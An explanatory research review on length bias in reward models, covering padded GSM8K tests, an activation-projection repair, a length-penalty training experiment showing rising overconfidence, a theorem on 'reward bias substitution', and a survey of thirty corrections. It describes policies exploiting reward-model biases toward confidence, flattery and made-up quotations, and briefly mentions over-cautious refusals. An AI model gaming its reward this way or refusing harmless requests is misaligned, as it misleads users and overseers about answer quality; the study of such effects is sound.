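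The researchers suggest that a reward model trained to detect length explicitly is less likely to score longer responses higher just for their length. Their results are consistent with this idea but do not test it directly. Their method also roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and they tried it only on models of up to eight billion parameters.

### Padding the right answer

All of these methods were designed for reward models that favour long answers. *One Bias After Another*, by Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and colleagues, used GSM8K problems to test whether leading reward models still do. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers selected one correct and one incorrect solution. They asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length, with more explanation and context but the same final answer.

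The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the padded correct ones 477. Each reward model scored all three, and the researchers counted how often it scored each correct solution above the incorrect one. If padding doesn't affect this choice, accuracy should be the same for the concise and padded solutions.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution scored above the wrong one | Padded correct solution scored above the wrong one | Change |
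|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, has the familiar bias toward longer text. It can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and it reaches 83.7 percent accuracy on the padded solutions mostly by choosing the longer one. The other four are biased toward shorter text. Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 ranked the wrong solution first on 19 percent of problems when the correct one was concise, and on 44 percent when it was padded.

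Some penalty for padding is defensible, since a reader might reasonably prefer a concise solution. But a wrong solution is worse than a wordy one, and by that standard the newer reward models penalize length too heavily. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't compare reward models trained with and without the curation.

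The rewriting itself may have caused part of the drop. Llama rewrote only the padded solution, without the double rewrite that *RATE* uses as a safeguard, so clumsy or mistaken additions could have lowered that solution's score. But all five reward models scored the same rewrites, and DeBERTa's scores rose sharply.

### Why correlations miss the penalty

A researcher who checked only correlations could easily have concluded that the newer reward models favour length. The table compares the effect of padding with the correlations between score and length that Fein and colleagues measured before any correction.

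| Reward model | Effect of padding on accuracy, in points | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | −25.0 | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −13.9 | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | −11.8 | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | −7.5 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

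The pooled correlations are positive for all five models. This could be because the better answers in RewardBench 2 tend to be longer, or because prompts that call for long answers happen to have high offsets. Within prompts, the three Skywork models have small positive correlations on AlpacaEval and almost none on GSM8K, though all three penalize padding.

These results are compatible, because a policy's naturally longer answers often contain more information, while the padded solutions mostly explain the same steps at greater length. A reward model can reward the extra information and penalize the padding. Extra information may also be why Skywork-V2-Llama-8B tended to score longer answers higher in the PIKA data. The padding test makes word count a less likely cause, although results from padded mathematics solutions may not carry over to chat answers.

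### Removing the padding direction

Fein and colleagues' repair works inside the network and doesn't require retraining it. Before a reward model calculates its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers collect the activations h for padded and concise correct solutions and calculate the direction from one average to the other:

p = (mean h of padded solutions − mean h of concise solutions) / length of that difference

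Dividing by the length makes p a direction of size 1. For any new answer, the product p · h measures how far its activations lie along this direction, and the repair subtracts that part:

new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

With α set to 1, as in all the length experiments, the new activations have no component along p. The reward model then calculates the score from them as usual.

Suppose the activations have only two numbers, the padding direction is the first of them, and the score is −0.5 times the first number plus 1 times the second. A concise answer with activations (1, 2) scores 1.5, and a padded version with activations (3, 2) scores 0.5. Removing the first number gives both a score of 2. If the first weight were +0.5, the original scores would be 2.5 and 3.5, and removing the first number would still make both 2. This method therefore corrects a bias for or against padding, whereas a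 fixed penalty per word would make a judge that already penalizes padding penalize it more.

The next table gives the results after the repair. The first two columns and RewardBench 2 use the direction found on GSM8K. "Best of 64" is the share of 807 held-out GSM8K problems for which the reward model picked a correct solution from 64 candidates.

| Reward model | Concise over wrong, after | Padded over wrong, after | Best of 64 | RewardBench 2 |
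|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% | 32.8 to 36.4% | 26.4 to 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | 81.9% | 75.5% | 71.5 to 71.3% | 79.8 to 77.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | 71.9 to 71.9% | 85.4 to 85.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | 65.8 to 65.7% | 69.8 to 69.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | 68.3 to 68.5% | 89.4 to 89.5% |
| Average | | | 62.1 to 62.8% | 70.1 to 69.3% |

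The repair almost closed the gap for DeBERTa and shrank it from 25 points to 6.4 for Llama-3.1-8B-RB2. It helped Skywork-V2-Llama-8B least, reducing its gap from 7.5 points to 5.5. The newer models lost at most half a point of accuracy on concise solutions. DeBERTa's accuracy is slightly below chance with or without padding, which shows that a judge can be unbiased and still be inaccurate.

The rise in best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent came entirely from DeBERTa. The other four reward models changed by 0.2 points or less, which is one or two problems out of 807. Reducing the penalty for padding had almost no practical effect here, probably because a policy's ordinary solutions vary much less in padding than the test solutions did.

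The repair lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by an average of 0.8 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that it does not significantly degrade accuracy, based on a test that tolerates a loss of up to 5 points. They chose that margin because it matches the spread among the top five reward models on the leaderboard, so a loss within it could still move a model from first place to fifth. The losses were much smaller than that, and the largest among the newer models was 1.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B-RB2.

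### What the direction captures on ordinary prompts

For AlpacaEval, the researchers calculated a new direction for each reward model, using the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts in place of padded and concise solutions. The average size of the within-prompt correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on 512 other prompts, and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. The curve correction by Huang and colleagues left larger average correlations on both sets.

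A correlation near zero may not be the right target on AlpacaEval. The two longest answers to a prompt may contain more useful detail than the two shortest, or more rambling, and the direction will include whatever typically differs between them. Removing it may therefore make the reward model worse at recognizing a complete answer. This may be why the repair worsened the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-RB2, which had little correlation to correct. For the other four reward models, the corrected choices won 51.5 to 54.4 percent of length-controlled comparisons with the original ones.

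The researchers also tested whether a single direction is enough to represent padding. For each reward model, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish padded from concise solutions by their activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. The first classifiers had an AUC of 0.84 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The second had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.66 for four reward models but still 0.77 for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, which apparently represents padding in several directions.

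Fein and colleagues acknowledge that how well the repair works depends on both the reward model and the examples used to find the direction, so they didn't reuse the mathematics direction on AlpacaEval. Most of their tests use questions with checkable answers, and they note that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing. They also didn't train policies on the repaired reward models. The same method didn't correct other biases, including sensitivity to the style of particular language models.

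### Measuring the sign before correcting a judge

Correcting a judge's scores in the wrong direction is worse than leaving them alone. Suppose runs A and B are equally good, but A pads its answers and the judge takes off 0.3 points for the padding. A researcher sees a positive pooled correlation between length and score, assumes that the judge rewards length, and subtracts another 0.2 points from A. A then appears 0.5 points worse than B, when the right correction was to add 0.3 points to A's score.

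Researchers therefore have to measure the sign of the length effect for each evaluator reward model, and they can't reliably infer its size from a related model. The three Skywork models share a training method, yet padding lowered their accuracy by anywhere from 7.5 to 13.9 points. For prompts with checkable answers, a researcher can repeat the padding test with correct and incorrect answers from the runs under comparison. For open-ended prompts, double rewrites of the runs' own answers are a better guide than correlations. If the sign differs between mathematics and chat, a single correction for both would make one of them worse.

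Knowing the direction of an evaluator's length bias can be useful even without correcting for it. If an evaluator penalizes padding and still scores the run with longer answers higher, a preference for length can't be the reason. A higher score for the run with shorter answers is less informative, because the penalty could have produced it. In that case, the result could be checked with a second evaluator that slightly favours longer answers but is accurate on answers of equal length. If both evaluators prefer the same run, their opposite length biases can't both explain the result.

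## What a length penalty does to accuracy and confidence

The most direct way to stop a policy from writing longer answers is to subtract some reward for every token. When Lamparth and colleagues tried this, answers became shorter, but the policy got more factual questions wrong and became slightly more confident in its answers. They call this *reward bias substitution*, in which a correction removes one bias from the reward and training then pushes the policy toward another.

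### Twelve training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, here four, and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The reward was

reward = Skywork score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four seeds at each value, for 600 steps on general chat prompts. They then gave every policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1,000 short-answer factual questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each policy also stated the probability that its answer was right.

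| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC (also called AUC) here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

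Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strong penalty. The policy became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence accounts for the other 4.

The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions accounts for only about 3 points in either direction, so the four seeds must have differed widely. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance.

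### What the runs without a penalty establish

The runs with λ = 0 had no length penalty but used the same starting policy, reward model, prompts and settings as the others. Their accuracy, confidence and AUROC were almost the same after training as before. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the damage at λ = 8, at least for this policy and reward model.

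The result doesn't show how the length penalty increased confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. Independent evidence supports the second point. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to the same answers, and every reward model it tested tended to favour the versions with high scores. *One Bias After Another* found that a bias toward overconfidence persists in recent reward models.

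The researchers did not measure whether the Skywork model gave higher scores to these policies' more confident answers. They propose regressing score on stated confidence within each prompt, controlling for length. Runs with the length penalty as the only reward would also help. If accuracy fell just as far in those runs, higher reward model scores for confidence could not explain the drop.

### Did shorter answers just lose information?

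A simpler explanation is that a policy under pressure to be brief leaves things out, including things it needs to get the answer right. TriviaQA answers are usually a name or a short phrase, so they leave little to cut, but the policy may have learned to skip reasoning before answering. The lengths in the table come from chat prompts, so they don't show whether TriviaQA answers became shorter. The steady MMLU score doesn't show whether this explanation is right either, because MMLU answers are a single letter with or without the penalty.

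The strong penalty (λ = 8) was also severe, lowering the reward by 4 points for fifty extra tokens. If Skywork's scores keep their Bradley-Terry meaning, a 4-point lead corresponds to a 98 percent chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Fifty useful tokens would therefore raise the penalized reward only if the reward model put that chance above 98 percent. There was little excess length to remove, because answers grew by only 12 tokens without a penalty. The 256-token cap in training probably limited that growth. With the strong penalty, the average answer was 22 tokens shorter than the starting policy's.

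A length reward can also discourage correct answers directly. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer in its group, 0.5 for a longer correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy writes eight correct answers to an easy problem, four short and four long, the average reward is 0.75, so training makes the long answers less probable. If only four of the eight were correct, two short and two long, the average would be 0.375, and training would still encourage the long correct answers. The reward therefore starts to discourage long correct answers once the policy gets most answers right.

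Lost information would explain the fall in accuracy, and perhaps the fall in AUROC, because a policy that checks less may be worse at detecting its mistakes. It explains the rise in stated confidence less easily, but that rise was only 4 points. Both explanations could be partly right.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a similar length penalty still got worse late in training, this time by refusing too cautiously. That study gave examples of the refusals but did not measure them against a run without the penalty. A LessWrong post by Luc Feron and a colleague, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, reports milder results from training two models on mathematics with a penalty on the length of their reasoning. The models took some shortcuts, none of which worried the researchers, and became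 more faithful in their reasoning on a test that plants hints in MMLU questions. Mathematics has checkable answers, so training on it need not involve a reward model that favours confidence.

### Five possible outcomes

To describe what a correction can do, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained from the same starting point, one on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. They compare the policies on true quality and on *spurious* features, excluding the feature that the correction targets. A feature is spurious if it doesn't affect true quality when the other features are held fixed.

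| Outcome | Average true quality | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | rises | unchanged |
| Improvement with a side effect | rises | at least one changes |
| One bias replaced by another | falls or stays the same | at least one changes |
| Overcorrection | falls | unchanged |
| No effect | unchanged | unchanged |

Here, "overcorrection" covers only cases where no other spurious feature changes, which is narrower than its usual meaning. The researchers treat TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and confidence as a spurious feature, so they classify the λ = 8 result as one bias replacing another rather than as overcorrection.

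That label depends on how quality is measured. If MMLU accuracy stood for true quality, the result would still count as substitution, but a harmless one. The label is unknown if quality means how well the policy answers chat requests, because the researchers report no quality ratings for those answers.

### Why a fixed test set can't identify the outcome

Before training a policy with a corrected reward model, developers usually check the correction on a fixed set of prompts and answers, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish between real improvement, improvement with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every answer in the set.

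The proof constructs four cases that look identical on the test set. Each answer has three independent features there, which can be called length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length:

original reward = length + confidence + quality

corrected reward = confidence + quality

The four cases use the same test set, reward model and correction, so each test-set score is the same in all four. They differ only in the starting policy, specifically in how length relates to the other two features in its answers.

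Training on a reward raises everything that goes along with the reward in the starting policy's answers. If its longer answers also tend to be better, a bonus for length brings some quality with it, and removing the bonus loses that quality. When each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 1, the effect of the correction is simply

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence)

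change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality)

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real improvement |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | One bias replaced by another |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

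Confidence falls in two of these cases, but it would rise, as in the experiment, if the starting policy's longer answers were more hesitant than its shorter ones.

These formulas don't include the reward model's weight on confidence, so confidence would change by the same amount if that weight were zero. In this construction, a correlation in the starting policy's answers is therefore enough to produce what the paper calls substitution, even if there is no second bias for training to exploit. The rise in confidence in the experiment could have happened the same way.

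The theorem assumes ideal training, in which the policy reaches the exact optimum for its reward and KL penalty. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy. If they did, a researcher who knew β could estimate what the trained policy would do by weighting each answer by exp(reward / β). This estimate is poor when training leads to answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

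The result proves that four bad cases for a test set exist, but not that they are common. A test-set score can still be a useful guide, as reward model accuracy was in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. But the outcome depends on how the starting policy's answers vary, and adding more prompts or categories to a benchmark doesn't reveal that.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a length correction whose effect changed during training. The reward came from a frozen critic, a network that scores each answer, and its raw scores favoured short answers. The researchers estimated this bias as a curve and subtracted it at four strengths, from none to all of it. Answers became 35.2 percent shorter during training without the correction and 33.6 percent longer with the full correction. The researchers conclude that in both cases the policy was exploiting the remaining relation between length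 and reward.

Ranking accuracy can also stay the same when the scale of the scores changes. If a correction halves every difference between scores, the reward model still ranks answers in the same order, but training behaves as if β had doubled. The policy then stays closer to its starting point, and this effect of weaker training could be mistaken for a benefit of removing the bias. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a correction.

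### What measurements would be enough

The researchers also prove that the five outcomes can be told apart by measuring average true quality and the average of each spurious feature in the outputs of both trained policies. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. In practice, the result is useful as a list of what to measure.

The list requires someone to decide in advance which features are spurious, and the conclusion covers only those features. A researcher who tracks length, confidence and flattery can't rule out that the policy began to invent quotations. This is a realistic concern for the Skywork reward model in the experiment. The paper cites an audit in which Zifan Wang and two colleagues rewrote answers without changing their length. Among 17 candidate features, they found 10 that this reward model favoured and an LLM judge disliked, including a made-up quotation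 from a named official and triple spaces between words.

The theorem also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is only roughly true of text. For example, a very short answer has no room for ten bullet points. A policy could also become more confident when wrong and less confident when right, making it much less trustworthy, while its average confidence stayed the same. The AUROC in the experiment is useful because it can reveal such a change.

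The hardest requirement is measuring true quality. If developers could do this for any answer, they would hardly need a reward model. For open-ended requests they have to use a proxy, such as human ratings, an LLM judge or a set of factual questions. A judge that also favours confident answers could rate the more confident policy higher and make a case of substitution look like an improvement. A factual test avoids this problem but covers only part of what users want. With imperfect measures, the theorem no longer guarantees the right label.

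When quality does fall, Lamparth and colleagues suggest a few more training runs to help find the cause, each with only part of the correction, such as a quarter, a half or three quarters. If some fraction gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful. Their own experiment tested only two penalty strengths, and even the weaker one brought average length slightly below the starting policy's.

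### A survey of thirty corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied these standards to 30 published works on correcting reward or preference training, many of them about length. They checked whether each work tested a trained policy's outputs, or answers selected by best-of-N, for changes in quality compared with the uncorrected method and for changes in spurious features that the correction did not target. None of the 30 reported enough to establish a real improvement.

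Five works had evidence of lower quality in at least one setting. For the curve correction by Huang and colleagues and the projection method in *One Bias After Another*, that evidence came from the survey team's own best-of-64 tests. Data balancing in *A Long Way to Go* lowered the win rate on one dataset. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, GPT-4o rated the policy from an ordinary reward model above one trained with balanced data, by 45 percent to 25 percent. Balancing had shortened answers from 198 tokens before training to 125 after.

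In the fifth work, Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO. At one setting of β, the win rate on Reddit summaries fell from about 56 to about 45 percent. They described the change as not statistically significant, while the survey team estimates that it is. Each setting had only one training run, so neither calculation includes variation between seeds.

Twelve more works reported better quality but didn't track enough other features to rule out a side effect. A few measured length, and one also measured refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. None measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. The remaining 13 either did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality or did not measure it.

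A verdict of "not certified" is much weaker than a verdict of failure. The improvements in the 12 works with better quality may all be real, and a developer who cares mainly about quality would still want an improvement with a small side effect. No finite list of features can fully meet the standard, either. But the missing confidence measurements matter, because hedging is one of the easiest things for a policy to drop when longer responses receive less reward.

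### Confidence and agreement at equal length

The same gap affects comparisons between training runs. Suppose runs A and B both average 170 tokens. A's answers are better by 0.2 points, but B's are more assertive, and the judge gives 0.3 points for an assertive tone, so B scores 0.1 higher. Length control doesn't change this result because the average lengths are already equal. Matching lengths may even help B a little, since A uses some of its 170 tokens for caveats while B can use them for more claims.

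A correction that raises the scores of short answers could also raise the scores of flattering ones. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that an LLM judge classed as endorsing the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt.

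This relation isn't stable enough to correct for with a fixed formula. The same models' separate verdicts on whether the poster was at fault had no reliable relation to length. In an earlier abstract, Lamparth and colleagues reported that the relation reversed when human and LLM judges disagreed, a claim missing from the fuller version of the paper. *The Granularity Gap* found that longer answers were more sycophantic overall. In the length-penalty experiment, the policies' tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objected did not change significantly.

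After two training runs have finished, a researcher can compare the resulting policies directly, whereas someone testing a correction in advance has to guess from a fixed test set what training will do. The researcher can ask both policies the same factual questions and compare their accuracy and stated confidence, then object to their correct answers and count how often each policy changes them.

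The judge also needs to be tested, which a researcher can do by having it score the same answers with high and low stated confidence, as in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. If the high-confidence version scores 0.2 points higher on average, and B states high confidence in 30 percentage points more of its answers than A does, stated confidence would account for about 0.06 points of B's lead. This estimate is rough because the wording of a whole answer can also convey an assertive tone.

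Subtracting the 0.06 points would be right only if B's extra confidence were unjustified. Users benefit from knowing when an answer is reliable, so a run deserves some credit if its answers are confident when right and doubtful when wrong. If B's answers to the factual questions are more confident than A's but no more accurate, and B's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, the judge is probably rewarding tone.
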